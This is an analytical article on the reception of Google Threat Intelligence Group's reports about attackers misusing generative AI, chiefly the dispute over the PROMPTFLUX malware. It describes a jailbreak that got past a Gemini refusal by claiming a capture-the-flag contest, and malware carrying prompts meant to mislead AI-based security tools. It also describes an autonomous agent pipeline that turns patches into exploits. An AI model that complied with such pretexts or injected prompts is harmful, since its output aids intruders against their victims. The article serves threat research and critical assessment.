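# Reception and criticism of Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports on the misuse of generative AI

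## The reports, and how the first was received in January 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the unit of Google that tracks hackers and online influence campaigns. It combines two older teams, Mandiant Intelligence and the Threat Analysis Group, to protect Google, its users and its customers. Since January 2025, GTIG has published six reports on how government hackers and ordinary criminals use generative AI, including Google's AI assistant, Gemini. Much of the evidence consists of what suspected attackers typed into a product that Google runs. Outsiders rarely see such material and have to take much of it on trust. Most arguments about the reports concern this reliance on trust.

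Gemini is a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text or code in answer to a written prompt. Security researchers call a state-backed hacking group an advanced persistent threat (APT) and give many of these groups numbers, such as APT42, which works for Iran, and APT41, which works for China. Influence campaigns, which GTIG calls information operations, are coordinated attempts to sway people online by deception, such as by using fake profiles.

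The six reports, which GTIG has titled *AI Threat Tracker* since the second, are these:

- 29 January 2025: Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), on state-backed groups and influence campaigns that used Gemini.
- 5 November 2025: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), on malware that queries a language model while it runs, in which GTIG saw "a new operational phase of AI abuse".
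- 12 February 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. GTIG calls it model extraction when someone does it to Gemini without permission, and counted more than 100,000 prompts in one such campaign.
- 11 May 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on the first attack code for a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists yet) that GTIG believes criminals developed with AI.
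- 8 September 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, picked out a case in which attackers planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.
- 16 November 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on attacks that need no human operator. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, described an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

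### What Google can see, and what it cannot

The most direct evidence comes from Gemini accounts. GTIG tracks known groups by what Google describes only as a wide variety of technical signals. It looks for the same signals among users of Google's services, then examines the matching accounts' requests to Gemini. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients, contributes evidence that attackers leave on victims' networks. Google listed that casework among the sources of the May 2026 report.

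GTIG also studies malware samples, some of them from VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning uploaded files with many antivirus engines. Malware authors upload their own files to check whether antivirus products detect them, and those uploads leave a record. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, a program that fetches and launches other malware. A single VirusTotal submitter had uploaded many slightly different versions of it, which GTIG took as a sign that one person or a small group was still testing it. A sample like this proves that somebody wrote the program, but not that it ever harmed anyone.

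HONESTCUE is also an example of runtime use of an LLM, the main subject of the later reports. Most attackers who use AI do so while writing their malware, as any programmer might, and the finished program contains no AI. HONESTCUE sends a prompt to Gemini while it is running, receives source code in reply, and compiles that code in the computer's memory. A program whose code keeps changing may evade signature-based detection, which recognises malware by what its code looks like. New code that does the same things is little help against behavioural detection, which recognises malware by what it does on a machine, such as copying itself into the startup folder or sending documents to an unfamiliar server.

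Google sees much less of how attackers use models other than Gemini, because those prompts go to another company or, when a group runs a model on its own computers, to no company. GTIG must also recognise a user as a member of a group before it can count them. In May 2026 Google described middlemen and automated sign-up systems that give attackers anonymous access to premium models, so some of the people GTIG misses are deliberately hiding their identity. For the zero-day in the same report, GTIG worked without account data. It did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, and it inferred the role of AI from the code, which had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score.

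These blind spots limit what can be concluded from the first report. GTIG found only three Russian state-backed groups on Gemini, and most of their limited use looked harmless. Google admitted that the reasons were unclear. The groups might have avoided Western platforms for fear of monitoring, used Russian models or their own, or preferred another Western product. Under any of these explanations, low use of Gemini would be almost no guide to how much Russian hackers rely on AI. GTIG could also tell that members of the North Korean group APT43 had visited several public AI tools, but not why.

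### The findings of January 2025

For the first report, GTIG investigated prompts that state-backed groups and influence campaigns had entered into the Gemini web application, and analysts reviewed them with the help of an LLM. A Google spokesperson said the research was done in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. GTIG complained that discussion of AI and hacking had stayed mostly theoretical, and it wanted to find out what attackers were doing in practice and whether any of it was new.

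State-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and Google reported the highest volume from Iran and China. More than ten Iranian groups used it, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of their use. APT42 researched defence experts and organisations, wrote phishing material, and asked for a list of critical software flaws from 2023. More than 20 Chinese groups used Gemini, and GTIG compared their questions to those of an IT administrator trying to save time. One group asked how to sign a plug-in for Microsoft Outlook and install it silently on every computer in a network. An administrator might well ask the same question, but GTIG read it as hostile because of who was asking.

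Nine North Korean groups used Gemini to research targets, get help with malware, draft cover letters and look up salaries. GTIG linked the job hunting to North Korea's scheme to place IT workers in Western companies under false identities. The Russian groups used Gemini to rewrite public malware in another programming language and add encryption to existing code. Iranian campaigns sent three quarters of the prompts from influence campaigns, often for translation, rewriting and headlines optimized for search engines.

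Attackers made few attempts to jailbreak Gemini, that is, to prompt it into doing what its developers trained it to refuse, and those attempts were crude. They copied public jailbreaks and added a request for something like ransomware. One group used this method to get Python code that converts text from one encoding to another, a fairly harmless task, but Gemini refused to write the same thing in VBScript. The group then tried another public jailbreak to get a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and gave up when Gemini refused again. In 2025 Google called such attempts unsuccessful; its later summary, *AI risk and resilience*, calls them "largely unsuccessful".

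GTIG concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". AI let attackers work faster and in greater volume, and it helped beginners learn, but GTIG saw no new capabilities. For skilled hackers, GTIG compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that attackers had used for years.

GTIG wrote that Gemini had not produced "malware or other content that could plausibly be used" in a successful campaign. This sentence is easy to read too broadly, because it comes from a passage about failed attempts to abuse Google's own products, such as Gmail and Chrome. Elsewhere in the report, GTIG recorded two uses of Gemini that could plausibly help a campaign. Gemini gave a North Korean group short pieces of code for detecting virtual machines, the sealed-off environments in which researchers examine malware, and APT42 used it to write phishing material.

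### How the press and the industry responded

Most coverage summarised the report, and any judgement was in the framing. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) called the situation "not quite as bad as it could be". Lazzaro's *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks* (2025), in Fortune's AI newsletter, gave equal weight to the hackers' greater speed and their lack of new methods, then warned against complacency. TechTarget led with the attackers' failure to exploit Gemini for significant gain. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* counted the groups and noted that the findings agreed with a report by Microsoft and OpenAI from the year before.

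Some summaries understated or overstated the report's findings. SiliconANGLE wrote that Gemini's safeguards had prevented its use for phishing, but the report's material on APT42 contradicts this. Voice of America's *Generative AI makes Chinese, Iranian hackers more efficient, report says* said hackers were using Gemini to "supercharge" their attacks, a stronger word than GTIG's evidence of productivity gains supports.

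Praise was less common, and was mostly for disclosing anything at all. The warmest came in *Reality Check*, a post by CovertSwarm, a company that attacks its clients' systems on request to find weaknesses. The post welcomed "hard data on how threat actors are actually using AI" after years of catastrophising by the security industry. It also took the failed jailbreaks as proof that AI companies' controls work, though the only evidence for that was Google's account of its own controls. It ends by recommending CovertSwarm's attack subscription, arguing that faster attackers call for constant testing. Another security vendor, Anvilogic, credited GTIG with "real-world insights" in *Google Unveils State-Sponsored Hackers’ AI Experiments on Gemini* (2025).

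Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law firm's blog with no security product to sell, called the report "well worth the read" and GTIG's commitment to sharing its findings an "excellent mission" in *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025). Volz and McMillan, in The Wall Street Journal, were less enthusiastic but also noted the report's novelty, describing its findings as "some of the first" to show how foreign adversaries used AI.

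The most significant opinions came from two researchers who had their own data and spoke to TechTarget. Alex Delamotte of SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, said that GTIG's findings matched what she and other researchers had observed. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, another security company, said much the same and added that his team still saw no sophisticated or previously unseen malware made with AI. Their agreement with GTIG's calm assessment is more credible because their employers sell protection against hackers and would have benefited at least as much from a frightening one. However, neither gave figures in the article, so readers can't check the private evidence that led Google, SentinelOne and Check Point to similar conclusions.

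Delamotte also made the most useful objection, that Gemini's refusal to write openly malicious code matters less than it seems because attackers can get a great deal of help without asking for such code. Her example, which GTIG itself had reported, was the Chinese group that had Gemini write code for reading Windows event logs remotely. Such code doesn't break a model's rules, but it still saves an intruder time, much as open-source tools have long saved time for the testers companies hire to attack their systems.

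Other published criticism from those weeks is hard to find. The closest was an aside in Thomson's *Google to Iran* (2025), in The Register, that foreign governments were using Google's AI for bad things but that it was not too bad, "or so we're told". The article also wrongly attributed to Iran 75% of all the use that Google had observed from the four main countries; GTIG's figure covered only influence campaigns. A finding of modest effects probably left critics of AI hype with little to attack. Only Thomson's aside hinted that a company would naturally find its own product fairly safe, although Google put the finding to political use on the day of publication. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that day that defenders were "still ahead -- for now" and asked for government policies to help American companies keep their lead in AI.

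### What an outsider could check

GTIG disclosed more about attackers' use of an AI product than almost anyone had before, but it published little that outsiders could use to test its conclusions, so CovertSwarm was generous in using the term "hard data".

| What a check would require | What Google gave in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | Exact or minimum counts for Iran, China, North Korea and Russia, and no breakdown for the other countries |
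| Number of accounts and prompts | No totals, only shares such as "over 30%" |
| The attackers' prompts | Descriptions and paraphrases |
| Grounds for tying an account to a group | A general reference to technical signals |
| How often Gemini refused | Individual examples, no rate |
| Dates of the data | "The period of analysis"; the year came from a spokesperson |

The most serious omission is the total number of prompts. Without it, APT42's share of Iranian use could represent a few dozen prompts or many thousands. The group counts are also flawed, because GTIG selected users by identity rather than by what they asked. A group counts as a user of Gemini even if, like the Russian groups, it asked mostly harmless questions. The handful of refusals is also not enough to work out how often Gemini helped.

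Google has good reasons to withhold some of this. A precise account of how GTIG recognises APT42 would show the group how to avoid detection, and full transcripts could expose its targets. But Google could have published totals and refusal rates at little risk.

The gaps limit how broadly the main conclusion applies. When Google judged that Gemini's safeguards had held, it added the qualification "as observed in this dataset". It also made a broader claim, that current LLMs on their own were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. GTIG based this claim about the whole field mainly on groups it already knew and their use of one company's web application. The Gemini records could not have established the claim alone, but it was reasonable for early 2025 because SentinelLabs, Check Point and the earlier Microsoft and OpenAI report agreed with it.

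Nobody outside Google can reread APT42's prompts, but a rival security firm that obtains a malware sample can analyse it and judge how dangerous it is. GTIG's November 2025 report focused on malware, and it was received much more harshly.

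## The dispute over PROMPTFLUX in November 2025

In January 2025, GTIG had found that attackers were using AI mostly to save time. Its report of 5 November opened with a much bolder claim: attackers "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Critics focused their criticism on PROMPTFLUX, a program that GTIG itself had labelled experimental and that was designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code. The best evidence for the claim was a different program, PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian hackers had used against Ukraine.

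### The five malware families

Google listed five malware families, or groups of closely related samples, and marked each as experimental or observed in operations.

| Family | Type of program | Role of AI | GTIG's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Dropper, which installs other software | Gemini is supposed to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | A model writes its scripts while it runs | Experimental |
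| PROMPTSTEAL | Document stealer | A model writes its Windows commands while it runs | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Stealer of software developers' login tokens | AI tools on the victim's machine search for more secrets | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control | Contains prompts meant to mislead AI-based defences | Observed in operations |

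Attackers had used three of the five malware families, so the opening claim was literally accurate. But GTIG presented runtime use of an LLM as the new development, and only one of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, relied on a model for its main job. QUIETVAULT uses AI only to look for secrets beyond the login tokens it mainly targets. FRUITSHELL's prompts are aimed at security products that use an LLM to inspect suspicious files, and GTIG did not describe FRUITSHELL as querying a model itself.

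PROMPTLOCK came from academic researchers rather than attackers. ESET (2025), a security company, had announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. On 3 September, the company added that the samples closely resembled a research prototype that Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, had built at New York University. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, confirmed the connection in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. GTIG called PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept in its table but left out the academic origin that ESET had made public two months earlier.

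Recorded Future, a rival threat intelligence company, came to similar conclusions about the five programs. Its *AI Malware* rates such programs on a five-level scale of maturity. It puts PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK at level 1, for experiments, FRUITSHELL at level 2, and PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT at level 3, at which attackers build AI into the attack itself. Recorded Future also complained that many "first-ever" announcements about AI malware rested on thin or experimental evidence.

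The rest of GTIG's report updated its evidence from Gemini accounts. A China-linked group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a kind of hacking competition, and got useful help, unlike the users behind the failed jailbreaks reported in January. An Iranian group gave Gemini a script containing the address of its own control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign. GTIG wrote that most of the state-backed activity it described resembled its January findings, with gains in productivity but no new capabilities, so the claim of a new phase depended almost entirely on the malware.

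### What PROMPTFLUX was meant to do

PROMPTFLUX is written in VBScript, a scripting language for Windows. It opens a decoy installer while a module called "Thinking Robot" periodically requests code from Gemini for getting past antivirus software. Its author intended it to rewrite itself and save the new version in the Startup folder, so that Windows would launch it whenever the user logged in. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

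GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), GTIG had been scanning VirusTotal uploads for code that contacted Gemini. GTIG's Steve Miller said in The Register's *Attackers abuse Gemini AI to develop ‘Thinking Robot’ malware* (2025) that the malware's author appeared to be testing how many antivirus engines detected it. Miller said this script stood out because such scripts very rarely contact an AI service.

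GTIG disclosed the program's limits. The program's author had "commented out" the self-modification function, marking its code so that the computer would skip it. PROMPTFLUX also capped its calls to Gemini, and GTIG saw no sign that it could compromise a victim's network or device. The program saved Gemini's replies in a log file. GTIG argued that the log and the disabled function together showed what the author was trying to build.

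There were other versions, including one that GTIG said instructed Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. GTIG could not tie PROMPTFLUX to a known group, but the file names suggested that financially motivated criminals were behind it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

### Marcus Hutchins's objections

The best-known critic was Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Hacker News (2025), he accused companies of "overblowing the significance of AI slop malware" and made three technical objections to PROMPTFLUX. *AI Autopsy*, an article in the magazine Assured Intelligence (O'Flaherty, 2025), reported that Hutchins had partly redacted the post by 25 November. It did not specify what he had removed or why, so the surviving quotations may include points he no longer stood by.

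Hutchins objected that the prompt assumed Gemini "just instinctively knows" how to evade antivirus software. He was largely right, because GTIG described nothing in PROMPTFLUX that would give Gemini information about which antivirus products to evade or whether they had caught the previous version. Without that information, Gemini could offer only general tricks, such as renaming variables or adding pointless steps.

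General tricks sometimes help, though. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), researchers had a model rewrite existing malware, fixed its mistakes by hand, and typically lowered antivirus detection rates by 10–15%. PROMPTFLUX had no human to fix mistakes, so it would probably have done worse. GTIG had suggested only that the technique was likely meant to evade signature-based detection. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Hutchins as saying that the security industry had already moved on from signature-based to behavioural detection.

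**Nothing ensures that the new code differs or works.** Hutchins wrote that PROMPTFLUX had no "entropy", or source of randomness, to make each version different. This part of the objection is weak, because language models normally supply randomness themselves. A model builds its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from likely options, so the same prompt can produce different code each time. Raz and colleagues saw this with the prototype behind PROMPTLOCK, where no two samples of generated code were identical, even when the prompts were.

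Antivirus software may still recognise the rewritten code, however. The hourly version prompted Gemini to carry over the original decoy, the key for accessing Gemini, and the instructions for the next rewrite. If those parts stayed recognisable, a signature could match them no matter how much the rest changed.

Hutchins's claim that nothing guaranteed working code was better supported. After running a new script, the New York University prototype had the model read the log, judge whether the script had worked, and suggest corrections if it hadn't. GTIG did not report such a check in PROMPTFLUX. Even with this check, the prototype's code for stealing files succeeded in only 65% of runs, its code for encrypting them in 85%, and its code for destroying them in 95%. The smaller of the two models tested also made mistakes that were easy to miss. Of its eight encryption programs that ran successfully,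 only one followed the specified method correctly.

Such failures would add up in a program that keeps rewriting itself. If each rewrite worked 95% of the time and each new version replaced the last, only about 29% of copies would still work after 24 hourly rewrites. The true rate for PROMPTFLUX is unknown, and an author could reduce the damage by keeping an old copy. GTIG wrote that the prompt in the hourly version ensured that each new variant would remain viable, but code written to that instruction would still need to be tested.

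One objection was that PROMPTFLUX's self-rewriting function was disabled. This was true of the "Thinking Robot" version, as GTIG had disclosed in the report. That version could request code from Gemini and record the reply, but could not use it to replace itself. The objection does not clearly apply to the hourly version, because GTIG did not say its rewriting function was disabled. But GTIG also gave no example of a rewritten copy that worked, and no detection rates before and after a rewrite. Its evidence showed what the malware's author wanted to build, but not whether any version could rewrite itself successfully.

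### How far other researchers agreed

Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told O'Flaherty that the discoveries were "pretty minor". Gee repeated Hutchins's point that Gemini does not know how to evade antivirus software and concluded that PROMPTFLUX "doesn't work". That goes further than the public evidence, since nobody had published a test of the hourly version. Gee's advice, which doesn't depend on that conclusion, was that large companies should fix basic security problems before worrying about AI malware, because they still lose months of business after someone phones a service desk and asks for a password reset.

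David Sancho of Trend Micro, a security company, argued that the new programs were no harder to detect than others and were more likely to break. Sancho said the programs need an outside AI service, so a call to Gemini from a network where nobody uses Gemini would be an obvious warning. Miller's account of how PROMPTFLUX stood out on VirusTotal supports this. Sancho also pointed out that Google had already disabled the keys the malware used, which would make new infections ineffective.

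But Sancho was wrong to describe all the samples as calling Gemini to modify their source code. In GTIG's table, only PROMPTFLUX does so. PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Hacker News (2025) had named the same model in July. PROMPTLOCK used an open model from OpenAI, according to ESET. The mistake weakens Sancho's broader argument, because Google can cut off a program that depends on Gemini but not one that uses another company's model, and no provider can cut off an attacker who runs an open model on their own server.

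Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4, a security training company, expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have "limited to no impact" on defenders for now. Kraemer cited Google as saying that PROMPTLOCK was in development and testing, but GTIG had written that about PROMPTFLUX. Kraemer also called PROMPTLOCK easy to detect because more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal caught it, though this means that well over half may have missed it. More than half of the scanners detected QUIETVAULT, which attackers had used.

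Rik Ferguson of Forescout, another security company, was more impressed. Ferguson said earlier AI-enabled malware existed, but this was the first to show AI operating inside the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack. That is a fair description of PROMPTSTEAL, but Ferguson also applied it to PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG had never seen in a real attack. Ferguson said both programs called an LLM to "mutate, plan and fetch fresh functions on demand".

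The security podcast Risky Business took up the subject on 10 November in a *Between Two Nerds* episode called "Why AI in malware is lame". The hosts, Uren and The Grugq (2025), discussed how criminals and even states were "being dumb about using AI", and linked to GTIG's report in their notes. They mocked the attackers, and a listener can agree with them while still accepting GTIG's evidence that attackers were using AI in this way.

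### PROMPTSTEAL and GTIG's defence

Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, had described PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG, in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The attackers used a hijacked email account to send government bodies a ZIP file that appeared to come from a ministry official. The program inside gathered details of the victim's computer, searched for Office documents, text files and PDFs, and sent them to the attackers.

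PROMPTSTEAL contained ordinary-language descriptions of the commands it needed, whereas most malware of this kind contains the commands themselves. While running, it sent the descriptions to Qwen and executed whatever commands came back without checking them. GTIG added that the program posed as an image generator and probably used stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face. Newer samples were better concealed, which suggested that the attackers thought the program worth developing.

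Independent sources support the main facts. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, linked the attacks to Russia's APT28 with moderate confidence. GTIG made the same attribution without that qualification. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, treats LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL as the same malware and calls it the first known to build AI directly into its attack workflow.

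PROMPTSTEAL is therefore strong evidence that a state-backed group had used an LLM at runtime outside the laboratory. None of Hutchins's three objections applies to it, because PROMPTSTEAL needed only a few routine Windows commands, which a coding model can readily supply. It did not have to rewrite itself or generate new code to evade antivirus software. For the same reason, the case is of little use in judging how much AI helped. APT28 could have put fixed commands in the program and stolen the same documents. Leaving them out may have made the file look less suspicious, but neither GTIG nor SSSCIP gave evidence that this made the attacks more successful.

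GTIG's public defence was milder than its opening claim. John Hultquist, its chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of the malware was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical", and that he expected it to become practical soon. Billy Leonard, GTIG's tech lead, told Axios, "This isn't 'the sky is falling, end of the world'". Neither answered Hutchins's technical points in these remarks.

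Leonard gave a reason to take the malware seriously even if PROMPTFLUX did not work. Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but attackers can download open models and may be able to weaken their safeguards. Leonard also said that safeguards on mainstream AI platforms had already driven many attackers to models available in the criminal underground. If so, blocking accounts would do more to prevent misuse of Gemini than to protect the victims of attacks.

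### Headlines and caveats

Some of the exaggeration in the press began with GTIG's own wording. In its summary, GTIG named PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together and wrote that "these tools" generated malicious scripts, obfuscated their own code and created functions on demand. PROMPTSTEAL used a model to write commands. PROMPTFLUX was meant to use one to disguise its own code, but this had not been shown to work. A reader could easily conclude that Russian hackers were already using malware that rewrote itself. Axios went further and wrote that both programs could do all three things.

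The headline on the Axios article, "AI-powered malware is here", was accurate for PROMPTSTEAL. The rest of the article was reasonably informative. Axios reported that Ukraine had discovered PROMPTSTEAL in July, that both programs were at an early stage, and that most attackers still relied on phishing and stolen passwords.

SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) was less careful. It reported that PROMPTFLUX rewrites its code every hour and "continually mutates" to avoid detection. The article noted that many of the examples were experimental, but not that PROMPTFLUX's developer had disabled the self-modification function in some samples. It also listed PROMPTLOCK among the new malware without mentioning that university researchers had built it. PC Gamer's *Great, now even malware is using LLMs to rewrite its code* likewise presented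 self-rewriting as already happening.

ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* made the opposite mistake. It took GTIG's statement that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a victim and applied it to the new techniques in general, although it also reported that PROMPTSTEAL had been "observed in operation". The reassuring headline also fit poorly with the comments of the experts ITPro quoted, who worked for security vendors. One predicted "massive problems for security teams", and another compared the discovery to a science fiction film come to life.

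Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* stayed close to GTIG's opening claim. So did *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by the GTIG analyst Larsen, although it described PROMPTFLUX as experimental malware that would "attempt self-modification". Decipher's *Google* (2025) used the most cautious wording, with a full headline that described attackers as "testing" AI while their malware ran. That description suited PROMPTFLUX well but understated PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28 had already used on Ukrainian targets.

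## Reactions to the 2026 reports, and what outside data showed

On 12 February 2026, three months after its PROMPTFLUX report, GTIG published a report that returned to the calmer tone of January 2025. Google wrote that GTIG had not yet seen state-backed groups or influence campaigns achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. GTIG described malware that queries a language model as a proof of concept and an early sign of what attackers might do later, whereas in November 2025 Google had called such malware "a significant step toward more autonomous and adaptive malware".

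The change was mostly in emphasis. GTIG had already cautioned in November that the malware was "still nascent", and in February it expected attackers to experiment more with it. Someone who read only the opening pages of both reports might conclude that the danger had receded, although the evidence was much the same.

The February evidence was better in one respect, because it connected prompts to a real attack. GTIG had often been able to see what attackers asked Gemini, but not what they did with the answers. This time it reported that a group it calls UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for login details and email addresses, and soon afterwards had targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The evidence doesn't show how much Gemini contributed, since an ordinary web search can also turn up email addresses.

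GTIG's accounts of HONESTCUE, an experimental program that sends prompts to Gemini, contradict each other. In February, GTIG wrote that HONESTCUE requests C# code for downloading and running other malware, and contrasted this with PROMPTFLUX, which was meant to update itself. In May, it wrote that HONESTCUE requests VBScript obfuscation techniques to modify itself. Those are features of PROMPTFLUX, so GTIG probably mixed up the two programs. No correction accompanies the sentence. The mistake doesn't affect the May report's main findings, but it could lead readers to count two self-rewriting programs instead of one.

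### The zero-day that GTIG attributed to AI

The May report's main claim was that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a zero-day. The attack was a Python script to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. It required a valid username and password. Several prominent criminal groups had planned to use it on a large scale, and GTIG worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw.

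GTIG wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals had made mistakes that probably interfered with the attack, another possible reason it failed. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* left out the uncertainty and said in its headline that Google had stopped the attack before it started.

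GTIG's public evidence that AI was involved came from the script's style, including its tutorial-style comments, invented severity score, detailed help menus and textbook formatting. The score is perhaps the best clue, because a criminal has little reason to make up a severity rating for a private tool, and language models often add plausible details nobody asked for.

This is good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script, but weak evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found it, described it to a model and asked for a script, with the same result. Darktrace, a security company, found similarly thorough comments in malware that exploited React2Shell. That flaw was already public, so the comments could not have been a sign that the attacker's AI had discovered it.

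GTIG's second argument was based on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted its own login rules. Automated scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss such contradictions, whereas a language model can infer what the developer intended and detect where the code departs from it. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but people also find such flaws by reading code, and GTIG noted that models struggle with the complex permission systems of large businesses.

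GTIG was also inconsistent about how much it knew. In the report, it expressed "high confidence" that a model had supported both the discovery of the flaw and its use in an attack. Yet CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that GTIG had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the flaw. The two statements are compatible only if "support" means something less than discovering the flaw. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of criminals using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, whereas SiliconANGLE called it the first confirmed case of a working exploit developed with AI.

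Google did not name the software, the criminals or the AI model, though it was confident that the model was neither Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for its cybersecurity capabilities. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reported that Google had also not disclosed the date or the intended victims. GTIG also did not explain how it had found the attack or publish the full script. Naming the software could have helped other attackers find users who hadn't installed the fix. But without the script, outside researchers could not judge the stylistic evidence.

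One outsider, former US National Security Agency cybersecurity director Rob Joyce, saw the findings before publication. He told The New York Times that the evidence was "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene", but warned that it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code. The comparison is apt because a fingerprint shows that someone was present but not what they did. The newspaper nevertheless reported in its headline, which Currier (2026) reposted on a blog, that the hackers had used AI "to Find a Major Software Flaw". GTIG's John Hultquist told the newspaper that Google had other indicators of AI's role but declined to discuss them.

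Some commentators turned immediately to policy. Common Dreams reported that the watchdog group Public Citizen was raising the alarm, and quoted an expert who called it irresponsible to release such technologies and worry about the consequences later. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who generally dislikes regulation, argued in Fortune (2026) that it was needed in this case. Neither position depends much on who found this flaw, because even sceptics were concerned about AI's growing ability to find flaws. Expel, the security company that employs Marcus Hutchins, warned in *The AI threat that's actually worth worrying about from Q1 2026* that AI was making undiscovered flaws cheaper to find.

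### Hutchins's broader case against the hype

Hutchins, the best-known critic of the PROMPTFLUX report, gave an interview about AI malware on 14 April 2026, before GTIG announced the zero-day. Scholes's *AI malware*, a post for Expel, explains the argument claim by claim.

Besides pointing to behavioural detection, Hutchins argued that self-rewriting malware is decades old. Criminals can buy reliable tools for making it, so they have little reason to use a less reliable method just because it involves AI. These points are a strong answer to concerns about PROMPTFLUX, but they are little reassurance to an organisation without behavioural detection on some of its machines.

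Hutchins thought AI helps less skilled attackers do more but doesn't give the best ones new abilities. Hutchins had tested this by trying to make malware with AI, both as an expert and as a beginner would. The beginner's malware usually didn't work. Someone with moderate skill got working programs, but because models tend to produce common answers, the programs relied on common techniques, which antivirus products are most likely to recognise. As an expert, Hutchins worked somewhat faster but found no new technique. The post doesn't name the models or give the number of attempts, so these results are closer to an experienced practitioner's impression than to a measurement.

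Hutchins was most sceptical about autonomous attacks. Hutchins said that language models "can't truly think or reason" and that somebody would first have to build a system around them and make it available. Scholes concluded that end-to-end attacks still needed "human-built pipelines and human direction". Expel last updated the post on 6 October 2026, about six weeks before GTIG published evidence against part of that conclusion.

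### From AI assistants to exploit_agent

The September report already described attackers handing more of the work to AI. CyberInsider explained that the attacker who stole login details in less than six hours had combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and ready-made instructions for AI agents. SecurityBrief described another attacker who used a victim's cloud account to set up AI services, then requested more graphics processors to run them.

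Hultquist went further in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, saying that AI use could be assumed of every attacker and that their operations had benefited. Defenders may well be sensible to plan on that assumption, but GTIG could not have observed every attacker. Riley (2026) pointed out in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that, as of the September report, GTIG had still seen no fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets.

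GTIG reported the first one on 16 November. On an unprotected server, it had found a system called exploit_agent, which connected several AI agents to language models, some from leading companies and some running locally. The system worked through these steps:

1. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after their makers released a security patch.
2. It used the differences to work out which flaw the patch had fixed.
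3. It wrote an exploit, or attack code, for that flaw.
4. It ran the exploit automatically, aiming at computers whose owners had not yet installed the patch.

Comments in the system's files were in Russian, and one called it a "pilot", according to Markovic. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggests that the operator had broken into real systems. But it also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, which are small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server, so the stolen data alone doesn't show how many victims exploit_agent had breached. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reported that Google did not disclose a number.

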